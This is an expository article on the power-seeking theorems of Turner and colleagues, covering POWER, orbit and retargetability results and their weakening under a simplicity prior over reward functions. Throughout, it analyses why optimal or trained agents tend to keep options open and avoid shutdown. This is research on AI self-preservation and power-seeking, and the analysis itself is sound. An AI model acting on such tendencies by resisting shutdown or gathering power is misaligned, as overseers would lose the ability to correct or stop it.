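# Power-seeking theorems under simplicity-weighted distributions over reward functions

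## Reward functions, options and description length

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment to maximize a numerical reward. They show that in environments with suitable symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. For example, an agent that shuts down permanently has only one outcome available, while one that stays on can still reach many, and usually at least one of those has a higher reward than shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to clarify an older dispute. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had hypothesized that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals, and critics suspected that the worry came from picturing machines as people.

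In these theorems, "most" means most of the rearrangements of a reward function, with each rearrangement counted once, however contrived it looks. Someone who expects an actual agent's reward function to have a fairly short description has a reason to give more weight to the reward functions that short programs compute. The question is whether, if most reward functions favor keeping options open, most of the simple ones do too. Stating this question exactly requires some decision theory and some of the theory of description length.

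### Environments, policies and reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues assume that both sets are finite and leave rewards out of the model at first, so that they can hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each state.

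For example, suppose a robot can go left from its start state into a shutdown state $S$ or right to a hub $H$, from which it can move to $A$ or $B$. The states $S$, $A$ and $B$ are terminal, meaning that the robot stays there whatever it does. Going left is an option-closing action because it leaves only one possible ending. Going right is option-preserving because it leaves a copy of what going left offers (one terminal state to settle in) plus a second terminal state.

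A policy assigns one action to each state. Its value is the sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and every reward function has at least one. The symbol $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ denotes the highest value from state $s$ under reward function $R$.

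In the small case the robot that goes left collects $\gamma R(S) + \gamma^2 R(S) + \dots$ after its first step. The robot that goes right collects $\gamma R(H)$ and then, from the second step on, the reward of whichever of $A$ and $B$ pays more. Dividing both sums by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ leaves a simple comparison:

- left is worth $R(S)$,
- right is worth $(1-\gamma)R(H) + \gamma \max\{R(A), R(B)\}$.

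When $\gamma$ is close to 0, the hub's own reward determines the agent's choice. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the hub's reward has little effect, and the choice depends on the reward where the path ends. In the limit, the agent maximizes its average reward per time step, and the states it passes through on the way have no effect. Alexander Turner made this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that only where the agent ends up matters, not what it does in the short term. If every path leads to a terminal state, an average-reward agent therefore only has to find the reachable terminal state with the highest reward and go there.

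### Optimality probability and POWER

Suppose we don't know the reward function, only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action is the probability that a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ has an optimal policy that takes the action. The definition allows ties, so the probabilities for left and right can add up to more than 1. For example, a reward function that gives the same reward everywhere makes both actions optimal and counts towards both probabilities.

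A common choice for $\mathcal{D}$ is IID rewards, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is near 0, the robot compares $R(S)$ and $R(H)$, which have the same distribution, so left is optimal with probability 1/2. If the robot maximizes average reward instead, it compares three endings that are equally likely to be best, so the probability that left is optimal falls to 1/3.

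Optimality probability belongs to actions. For states, Turner and colleagues define a measure that they write in capitals, POWER. They start from a view common in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they read "ability to achieve the goal $R$" as the optimal value under $R$. Averaging over goals gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \,\right].$$

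The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does next, so this reward does not reflect control over the future. The discounted weights of all later steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front divides by this sum, turning a total that would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 into an average on the scale of a single reward.

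With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw, and the hub has POWER 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay put or step to a neighbor that sends it straight back. The POWER of this state is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$. This is below 2/3 because, when the neighbor has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

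High POWER and high optimality probability usually go together, though neither implies the other. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Upgrading the teleporter to reach that place would slightly increase the agent's power, but for nearly every destination the upgrade would waste a time step. The paper also describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. Optimality probability is therefore the relevant quantity for predicting what an optimal agent does.

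Both measures also depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on the reward function that assigns 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to every other state, then shutdown has the most POWER of any state, and going there is optimal with probability 1. Without some further idea, the claim that "optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown" would therefore only restate the choice of distribution.

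### Permutations and orbits

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. A state permutation $\phi$ relabels the states. Applying it to a reward function moves the reward of each state $s$ to the state $\phi(s)$, which rearranges the rewards without changing their values. An involution is a permutation that, applied twice, returns every state to its original position. The simplest example is swapping two states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it.

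Let the three terminal states of the small case pay 5, 2 and 0 in some order. (The full definition permutes every state, but an average-reward agent ignores what the start and the hub pay, so the three endings are enough here.) The orbit has six members:

| Reward in $S$ | Reward in $A$ | Reward in $B$ | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | left, to shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | left, to shutdown |
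| 2 | 5 | 0 | right, to the hub |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | right, to the hub |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | right, to the hub |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | right, to the hub |

Swapping the rewards of $S$ and $A$ turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth, which pairs each reward function that makes shutdown optimal with one that makes the hub optimal. The swap also exchanges the last two rows, which both make the hub optimal, so the hub is optimal in four rows and shutdown in two. Orbits are smaller when rewards repeat. A reward function that assigns 1 to one ending and 0 to the others has an orbit of three, and a constant reward function has an orbit of one. The orbit theorems generalize this pairing to any environment in which one set of options contains a copy of another.

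A count of four to two doesn't determine a probability until the six rows have weights. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote, but concede in a footnote that this gives each member of an orbit the same weight, when people might specify some members more often than others. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to write down a good reward function. A preference for short descriptions is another way to weight the members unequally, and it has the advantage of an exact definition.

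### Description length and the simplicity prior

The definition of description length starts from prefix codes. A prefix code assigns each object a string of binary digits, called a code word, so that no code word is the beginning of another. A reader can therefore always tell where a code word ends. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) give the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the numbers 1 to 4. The string 0111100 can then only be split into 0, 111, 10 and 0, which means 1, 4, 2, 1.

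Short code words are a scarce resource. Once 0 is a word, no other word can begin with 0, which uses up half of all possible strings. The Kraft inequality makes this exact: a prefix code with word lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

For the four words above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth word can be added. No prefix code can have lengths 1, 1 and 2, which would sum to 1.25, because the two words of length 1 are 0 and 1, and every longer string starts with one of them. Without the prefix condition, the weights could not serve as probabilities, because the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ would add 1 to the sum for every $n$.

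Here the code words are programs for a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program and whose halting programs form a prefix code. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output $x$ and halt. A string of a million zeros has a short description because a program can print a zero a million times. The length of such a program depends on the number of zeros almost entirely through the bits that specify that number. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. By Grünwald and Vitányi's count, at most one string in 1,024 of any given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself.

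Specifying a number $n$ takes somewhat more bits than its binary digits alone, because the program must also mark where the digits end. A standard prefix code encodes the number of digits first and uses about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + 1$ bits in total. For a number near one million, this is roughly 30 bits, with 20 for the digits and 10 for their count. Numbers with a pattern can take far fewer bits. For example, a program can compute 524,288 as $2^{19}$, so it needs to encode only 2 and 19.

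Functions have description lengths too. For a reward function, $K(R)$ is the length of the shortest program that takes the label of a state and returns its reward. The simplicity prior then gives each reward function the weight

$$P(R) \propto 2^{-K(R)}.$$

The shortest programs on a prefix machine form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality these weights sum to at most 1 and can be rescaled to sum to exactly 1. Each bit saved doubles the weight. If there were only three reward functions, with descriptions of 10, 12 and 15 bits, their weights would be in the ratio 32:8:1, or about 78, 20 and 2 percent. One can also picture the prior as a machine fed with coin flips, where the chance that the flips produce a particular program of $l$ bits is $2^{-l}$.

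Because there are only countably many programs, the simplicity prior can give positive probability to every reward function that some program can compute. It gives no probability to the rest. Drawing rewards IID from a continuous distribution instead spreads probability over uncountably many reward functions, so each one has probability zero.

Three properties of $K$ matter for any argument that uses it.

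- **The reference machine matters only up to a constant.** A program in one language becomes a program in another if one puts a compiler in front of it, so two universal languages disagree about $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for all objects. Information theorists commonly ignore such constants. In a prior they are exponents, and a constant of 20 bits is a factor of about a million.
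- **Processing adds little.** If a computable function $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then $K(f(x))$ exceeds $K(x)$ by at most $K(f)$ and a constant, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* records among the standard facts about $K$. Permuting a reward function is processing of this sort.
- **No program computes $K$.** One can search for shorter and shorter descriptions of an object, but no general method shows that the search has reached the shortest. Claims about the simplicity prior are therefore inequalities, or estimates that rest on explicit programs.

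Grünwald and Vitányi call the distribution $2^{-K(x)}$ "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". Up to a constant factor, it provably gives every object at least as much weight as any other distribution whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The factor is large only if the other distribution takes many bits to describe.

### The toy environment

The small case with three endings scales up to a size at which the weighting makes a visible difference. In the toy environment, the agent again begins in a start state. One action leads to the shutdown state. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can reach any of $N$ other terminal states in one further step. Counting shutdown, there are

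$$M = N + 1 = 2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$$

terminal states. They carry the labels 1 to $M$, which are exactly the positive numbers that fit into 20 binary digits. The agent maximizes average reward.

For each label $j$, there is one toy reward function, $R_j$, which pays 1 in terminal state $j$ and 0 in every other state. Under $R_j$ the best average reward is 1, and the agent gets it only by settling in state $j$. Exactly one first action is optimal for each $j$. Any permutation of the terminal states maps the set of toy reward functions to itself, and swapping states $i$ and $j$ turns $R_i$ into $R_j$.

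Give each of the $M$ toy reward functions the same weight. Shutdown is then optimal for one of them, the one that pays in the shutdown state, and going to the hub is optimal for the remaining $N$. The optimality probability of shutdown is

$$\frac{1}{M} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 9.5 in ten million. IID rewards from a continuous distribution lead to the same figure, since each of the $M$ endings is equally likely to be the best. The POWER of the two states is as lopsided. With IID rewards uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown keeps its 1/2, while the hub gets the expected maximum of $N$ draws, $N/(N+1)$, which falls short of the highest possible reward by less than one part in a million.

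These figures depend heavily on how the model defines its states. In the AXRP interview, Turner used Pac-Man as an example, where a ghost can end the game early. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the argument seems to depend on what the final screen shows. If it shows the score, there are many different endings, and most of them require staying alive. Turner agreed that if every game ends on the same bare screen, average-reward agents have no particular tendency to survive. The toy environment stipulates that its $N$ other endings are distinct states, so a reward function can assign them different rewards.

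The uniform result doesn't depend on how the states are labelled. Whether the shutdown state is number 1 or number 733,412, it is optimal for one of the $M$ reward functions. Under a simplicity prior the label matters, because the program for $R_j$ consists of a fixed instruction (return 1 if the label equals $j$, otherwise 0) and a description of $j$, and some numbers take far fewer bits to describe than others.

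## What the power-seeking theorems prove without a prior

In the small case with three endings, swapping the rewards of $S$ and $A$ turned each reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors the hub. Turner and colleagues extend this pairing to any finite environment in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Their proof doesn't depend on how likely any reward function is, but it requires exact definitions of an option and of a copy.

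### Options as visit distributions

The visit distribution of a policy records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. It is a vector with one entry per state. Write $\mathbf{e}_s$ for the vector with a 1 in the entry for state $s$ and 0 everywhere else, and $s_t$ for the agent's state at step $t$. A policy $\pi$ that starts in $s$ then has the visit distribution

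$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

In the small case, an agent that goes left spends one step in the start state and every later step in $S$, so its visit distribution is $\mathbf{e}_{\text{start}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_S$. An agent that goes right and then settles in $A$ has the visit distribution $\mathbf{e}_{\text{start}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{e}_H + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_A$.

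A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's entry in the policy's visit distribution times the state's reward. The agent therefore chooses, from a finite set of visit distribution vectors, the one with the largest inner product with the reward vector. The theory calls each of these vectors an "option".

Some options can never be the only best one. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighboring states, alternating between them earns at most as much reward as staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and several of their conditions exclude them.

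For an agent that maximizes average reward, only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. The vectors of these shares are called recurrent state distributions. A terminal state $s$ contributes the vector $\mathbf{e}_s$, and a loop between two states contributes a vector with two entries of 1/2. From the start of the small case, the agent can reach exactly three recurrent state distributions, $\mathbf{e}_S$, $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$.

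### Copies and the swapping argument

A state permutation can rearrange both the entries of a visit distribution and the rewards. Applying the same permutation to both leaves their inner product unchanged, because each entry is still multiplied by the same reward. A set of options A contains a copy of a set B if some involution maps every option in B to an option in A.

This condition is hard to meet. At discount rates below 1, the options on the right of the small case do not contain a copy of the option on the left. The agent reaches $S$ in one step but needs two to reach $A$, so the vectors have different entries and no relabeling of states makes them match. Adding a corridor $C$ between the start state and $S$ makes a match possible. Going left is then worth $(1-\gamma)R(C) + \gamma R(S)$, while going right is still worth $(1-\gamma)R(H) + \gamma \max\{R(A), R(B)\}$.

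Let $\phi$ swap $C$ with $H$ and $S$ with $A$. It maps the left option to the option of going right and settling in $A$. Suppose left is strictly better under some reward function $R$, and swap the rewards using $\phi$.

1. Right is now worth $(1-\gamma)R(C) + \gamma\max\{R(S), R(B)\}$, which is at least what left was worth before.
2. Left is now worth $(1-\gamma)R(H) + \gamma R(A)$, which is at most what right was worth before.
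3. Left was worth more than right before the swap, so right is worth more than left after it.

The swap therefore turns every reward function that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better. Swapping again recovers the original, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that make right strictly better as ones that make left strictly better.

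Step 2 depends on $\phi$ being an involution. Suppose we instead used a rotation that moved the reward of $S$ to $A$, the reward of $A$ to the start state and the reward of the start state to $S$. Left would then lead to a reward that was never available through right, and left could still be the better action.

The reverse argument fails when $B$ has by far the highest reward, because right is then better both before and after the swap. Such reward functions are why an orbit can contain many more members for which the option-preserving action is better.

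### Strictly and weakly optimal

An action is strictly optimal if it does better than the alternative, and weakly optimal if it does at least as well. Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing only the strict cases, so ties count for neither action. In each orbit, right must be strictly optimal for at least as many reward functions as left.

It follows that right is weakly optimal for at least half of every orbit. This does not hold for strict optimality, because a constant reward function is alone in its orbit and makes all actions equally good.

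If the option-preserving action also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, such as $B$ here, Turner and colleagues can rule out the reverse tendency. So in at least some orbits, reward functions that strictly favor right outnumber those that strictly favor left, but the result doesn't guarantee this for every orbit.

The comparison also covers only two alternatives at a time. Most members of an orbit can give state $x$ less POWER than state $y$, and most can give $y$ less than $z$, without most of them satisfying both inequalities.

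### The conditions of the main results

Proposition 6.9 applies at any discount rate to a choice between an option-preserving action $a$ and an option-closing action $a'$ at state $s$. The options after $a$ must contain a copy of the options after $a'$. The conclusion that $a$ tends to be optimal also requires that, from $s$, the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of these two actions (or an action with the same effect) at $s$. The conclusion that $a$ tends to lead to more POWER instead requires that the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$.

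Because visit distributions record exact timing, few environments have the symmetry that this proposition needs. Theorem 6.13 drops the timing by assuming that the agent maximizes average reward. Take two sets $D$ and $D'$ of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from $s$. The theorem has two conditions:

- $D$ contains a copy of $D'$,
- no state that appears in $D$ or $D'$ also appears in the remaining non-dominated recurrent state distributions.

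Without the second condition, a swap between $D$ and $D'$ could also change the value of the agent's other options. If both conditions hold, average-optimal policies tend to end up in $D$ rather than $D'$.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. Suppose the agent can reach each of at least two states with certainty and stay there forever. Then, for any one of these states, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere else. If there is a third such state, the reverse tendency does not hold. The original small case satisfies all of this, because the extra step through the hub does not affect average reward.

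Both average-reward results concern where an agent ends up, which can differ from what it does first. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the center of a room. It tends not to stay there, but it may well pass through. Shutdown, however, is terminal, so tending not to end up there means tending not to go there at all.

A conclusion about actions in general requires a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

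### More copies, larger majorities

"At least half" is a weak guarantee for an agent that has one way to shut down and a million ways to carry on. Turner and colleagues left open whether having many suitable swaps would strengthen it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that having many suitable swaps does strengthen the guarantee.

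Suppose that the larger set of options contains $n$ copies of the smaller one and that the swap for each copy leaves the other copies in place. Every reward function that strictly favors the smaller set then has $n$ rearrangements that strictly favor the larger one. These rearrangements must also be distinct, so that none is counted twice. In the small case, if shutdown has the highest reward, swapping $S$ with $A$ puts that reward in $A$ and swapping $S$ with $B$ puts it in $B$, so no reward function can result from both swaps.

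Let $x$ be the share of an orbit that strictly favors the smaller set. At least $nx$ of the orbit strictly favors the larger set, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. So $x$ is at most $1/(n+1)$, and at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of every orbit makes the larger set weakly optimal. For the small case, with $n = 2$, this is the 2/3 that the table of six reward functions showed.

In the toy environment, each of the $N = 1{,}048{,}574$ endings behind the hub is a copy of the shutdown ending. Going to the hub is therefore optimal for at least $N/(N+1)$ of every orbit, and shutdown is strictly optimal for at most $1/M$, the same share as among the toy reward functions. The bound is exact when all rewards differ. If two endings share the highest reward, shutdown is never strictly optimal, because the agent can get the same reward through the hub.

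The numbers can become much larger when an agent has preferences over whole histories. Consider an agent that looks at a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 time steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and none of its later actions has any effect on what it observes. A utility function assigns a number to each complete sequence of images. Dying leads to a single sequence. If the agent flips the second pixel instead, it has 49 more steps with 10,000 choices each, so it can still produce

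$$10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$$

different sequences. At least $10^{196}/(10^{196}+1)$ of the rearrangements of any utility function make flipping the second pixel at least as good as dying.

The size of the majority depends on what the utility function can distinguish. If the image is only 2 by 2 pixels, survival still leaves $4^{49}$ sequences, about $3 \times 10^{29}$. But if a reward for each state replaces the utility function over sequences, the final image is a terminal state, and the agent maximizes average reward, then there are at most 16 copies of the dead ending, because four pixels can form only 16 images. The guaranteed share is then at most 16/17.

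### Retargetable decision rules

The swapping argument uses very little about optimality. It needs only that rearranging the rewards redirects the choice. Turner and Tadepalli turn this into a definition. Let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter $\theta$ picks an outcome in the set $X$. The parameter could be a reward function, but it could also be any other setting that one can permute. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

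$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta) > p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

With $n$ permutations whose results never coincide, at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit makes $B$ at least as probable as $A$.

The definition also requires the set of parameters to be closed under the permutations, so if $\theta$ is an allowed parameter, $\phi\cdot\theta$ must be one too. Suppose a designer uses only reward functions that give shutdown more reward than anything else. This set isn't closed, because swapping shutdown with any other ending produces a reward function outside it. No reward function in the set favors the hub. The set of reward functions computable by programs of at most 30 bits may not be closed either, because a rearranged reward function may need a longer program.

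Many decision rules qualify. The table lists the probability that the agent picks shutdown under some of them when the three endings have rewards 5, 2 and 0. Each column covers two of the six reward functions in the orbit.

| Decision rule | $S$ pays 5 | $S$ pays 2 | $S$ pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann: probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
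| Satisficing: random choice among rewards of at least 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Best of two random draws | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Quantilizing: random draw from the top half | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each rule has at most one column in which shutdown is more probable than the other two endings combined. A satisficer never favors shutdown, but it is indifferent in four of the six cases, so the guarantee has to allow ties. Even an agent that minimizes its reward usually avoids shutdown, because one of the other two endings usually has the lowest reward.

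Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the swaps map the full set of options to itself. For quantilizers, they prove it when the underlying random draw is uniform and conjecture it for some other draws. A rule that picks shutdown whatever its parameter is not retargetable.

Whether retargetability favors survival depends on what the agent is choosing between. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five actions at the start. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. A rule that assigns a reward to each immediate action and picks the best will tend to choose a fatal one, because there are more of them. A rule that ranks final outcomes will tend to climb down, because most outcomes lie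 beyond the ladder.

### Trained agents

In practice, reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, and the policy is rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as a decision procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

The proof covers a small case in which an agent chooses between five actions with fixed rewards over 100 trials. On each trial, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward so far, but with probability $\epsilon$ it tries another. At the end, it keeps the action it found best. The agent learns the best action with probability at least $1-(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$, which is over 99 percent for $\epsilon = 0.2$. Training therefore behaves almost like picking the action with the highest reward, and it is retargetable from any one action to the other four.

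"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" gives only a semi-formal argument for Montezuma's Revenge as a whole. It considers a reward that depends on which items the player holds at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not train policies that leave the first room, whatever the weights, so rearranging the weights cannot retarget it to the other rooms.

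An algorithm that explores further can be retargeted. Suppose it trains a policy that stays in the first room for the key even though there is a sword a few rooms away. The key must then have the higher weight, so swapping the two weights makes the algorithm train a policy that leaves the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that had solved the game by 2021, to be even more retargetable.

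They conjecture from this that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people can direct a useful algorithm to many different tasks. To get from retargetability to power-seeking, they also suppose that different reward functions would give a trained agent different internal goals. They label this as speculation and note that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues that reward. The theorem doesn't cover how training turns rewards into goals, so the argument that trained agents will seek power depends mostly on this assumption.

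### Where the conditions fail

The theorems do not prove that agents in environments with cycles keep as many states reachable as they can. For example, suppose there are four rooms in a row and an agent is in room 2. It can move back and forth between rooms 1 and 2, but the doors from room 2 to room 3 and from room 3 to room 4 are one-way. The agent can stay in any room indefinitely.

Going to room 1 leaves all four rooms within reach, while going to room 3 leaves only two. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the agent maximizes average reward. It goes to room 3 if the reward is in room 3 or 4, and to room 1 only if the reward is in room 1. Going to room 3 is therefore optimal for twice as many reward locations, even though it closes off half of the environment. The two actions don't form a fork, because the agent can also reach everything beyond room 3 by way of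 room 1, and going to room 1 and back gives it no new options.

A one-way chain of five states ending in shutdown has the same feature. An agent in the first state has the most POWER if it stays, but if only one of the five states has a reward, the agent should move on in four of the five cases. The corollary still holds, since the agent ends up in shutdown only if the reward is there.

Random transitions cause a more serious difficulty. Turner and colleagues apply their corollary to Pac-Man, where going left means immediate death and other directions leave thousands of possible endings. In a forum discussion of the theorems, a critic objected that the corollary doesn't apply if even one ghost moves at random. Immediate death leads to one final screen with certainty, so its vector has a single entry of 1. An agent that survives can't be certain of any particular final screen, because the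 screen also shows where the ghosts are, so every entry in its vectors is less than 1. Permuting a vector's entries doesn't change their values, so no permutation maps the vector for immediate death to a vector for survival.

When the condition fails, the conclusion can fail too. Suppose that shutdown always leads to $S$, while an agent that stays on can choose between two lotteries. One is equally likely to end in $A$ or $B$, and the other in $C$ or $D$. Suppose also that the five endings have rewards of 10, 9, 6, 0 and 0 in some order, which gives 60 arrangements.

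- If $S$ pays 10 or 9, shutdown is always better, because no lottery is worth more than 8 when $S$ pays 9, or more than 7.5 when it pays 10. This covers 24 arrangements.
- If $S$ pays 6, shutdown is better unless the 10 and the 9 are in the same lottery. It is better in 8 arrangements and worse in 4.
- If $S$ pays 0, staying on is better in all 24 arrangements.

Shutdown is therefore strictly optimal in 32 of the 60 arrangements, even though staying on offers more choices and more possible endings. But if one ending has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, staying on is better in four out of five arrangements. So when transitions are random, the direction of the tendency can depend on which rewards are being rearranged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy, and leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

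The tendency also disappears if utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. In the pixel environment, a dead agent can still choose a pixel at every step, although nothing happens. If utility depends only on observations, all these choices lead to the same history. If it depends on both, each sequence of choices produces a different history, and there are as many histories after dying as after surviving. An involution can then exchange the two sets completely, so within each orbit, the number of utility functions that make dying strictly better equals the number that make surviving strictly better. Including a log of past actions in the state can have a similar effect on rewards over states.

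### Counting without probabilities

Where the conditions do hold, for every reward function, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the members of its orbit make the option-preserving action weakly optimal. This applies to both simple and complicated reward functions, and the fraction is an unweighted count within one orbit.

Turner and colleagues also state their results for distributions over reward functions, where the results are easy to overinterpret. The orbit of a distribution is the set of distributions produced by relabeling the states. For at least half of the distributions in an orbit, the option-preserving action is at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative. IID rewards treat all states alike, so relabeling leaves their distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and the result must hold for that distribution.

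A distribution that treats states differently has a larger orbit and may itself belong to the minority. One example is the distribution that puts all its weight on rewarding shutdown. In the toy environment, relabeling the endings turns it into $N$ other distributions, and going to the hub is optimal with probability 1 under each of them. This agrees with the theorem, which counts permutations without assigning them probabilities.

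## From orbits to a simplicity prior

The orbit theorems give counts of rearrangements, but predicting what an agent will do requires probabilities. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, an agent that is unsure of its rewards generally has some credence in each possible reward function, and these credences, or weights, determine how likely each action is to be optimal. The swapping argument still gives a guarantee when the weights are unequal, but a weaker one. How much weaker depends on how much weight a reward function can lose when its rewards are swapped.

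### The swapping argument with unequal weights

Each reward function $R$ has a weight $w(R)$. $W_{\text{close}}$ is the total weight of the reward functions that make the option-closing action strictly better, and $W_{\text{keep}}$ is the total weight of those that make the option-preserving action strictly better. Reward functions that make both actions equally good, such as constant ones, count towards neither total.

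Let $\phi$ be an involution of the kind used in the orbit theorems, which turns every reward function that strictly favors closing into one that strictly favors keeping options open. Suppose that the rearranged version always has at least a fraction $q$ of the original's weight:

$$w(\phi\cdot R) \ge q\, w(R) \quad \text{for every } R \text{ that strictly favors closing.}$$

Then

$$W_{\text{keep}} \ge q\, W_{\text{close}}.$$

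To prove this, we apply $\phi$ to every reward function that favors closing. Each result favors keeping options open, so its weight is part of $W_{\text{keep}}$. As before, no two results coincide, so we count no weight twice. Each result weighs at least $q$ times as much as its original, and summing over all of them gives the inequality.

The option-preserving reward functions have at least $q/(1+q)$ of the combined weight of both sides. If all weights are equal, $q$ is 1 and the bound is the familiar one half.

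In the example with three endings and rewards 5, 2 and 0, suppose that the two reward functions that favor shutdown have weights of 40 and 20 percent, and the other four have 10 percent each. Swapping the rewards of $S$ and $A$ turns each function that favors shutdown into a different function with a weight of 10 percent. The ratios of new to old weight are 1/4 and 1/2. The lower one sets $q = 1/4$, which guarantees the functions that favor the hub at least 20 percent of the total weight. They actually have 40 percent. Part of the gap comes from using the lowest ratio for every pair. The rest comes from the two functions that give $B$ the highest reward, which favor the hub but are not swapped versions of the functions that favor shutdown.

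A few very unfavorable pairs need not ruin the guarantee. The worst ratio is easier to calculate, but the proof uses the average ratio, in which each reward function that favors closing counts in proportion to its weight.

### What a permutation costs in bits

Under the simplicity prior, a reward function loses weight only if its rearranged version needs a longer program. A program for $\phi\cdot R$ can apply $\phi$ to a state's label and run the program for $R$ on the result. The general bound on what processing adds to a description length then gives

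$$K(\phi\cdot R) \le K(R) + K(\phi) + O(1).$$

Here $O(1)$ stands for the few instructions that join the two programs, whose length depends on the reference machine but not on $R$ or $\phi$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the lemma holds with

$$q = 2^{-(K(\phi)+O(1))}.$$

The set of all computable reward functions of a finite environment is closed under permutations, as the lemma requires.

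In the coin-flip picture of the prior, the probability of $R$ can also be defined as the sum of the probabilities of all programs that output $R$, not only the shortest. The forum post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* uses this definition and cites the coding theorem, by which the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. The same argument proves the lemma for both. Putting the same instructions in front of every program for $R$ gives programs for $\phi\cdot R$, each longer by the same number of bits, so each program's probability falls by the same factor.

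The number of bits needed to specify a permutation depends on its pattern, not on how many states it moves. In the toy environment, the rule "flip the last binary digit of the label" moves almost all of the roughly one million terminal states and takes only a few instructions. Swapping two states with patternless labels moves only those two, but the program has to contain both labels, which take about 30 bits each. An involution with no pattern would take about 9.7 million bits, since there are roughly $2^{9{,}700{,}000}$ involutions on that many states.

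The table converts the total loss, $K(\phi)$ plus the joining instructions, into a guarantee.

| Bits lost | Fraction $q$ | Guaranteed share for keeping options open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,025, or about 1/1,000 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | about 3 in 100,000 |
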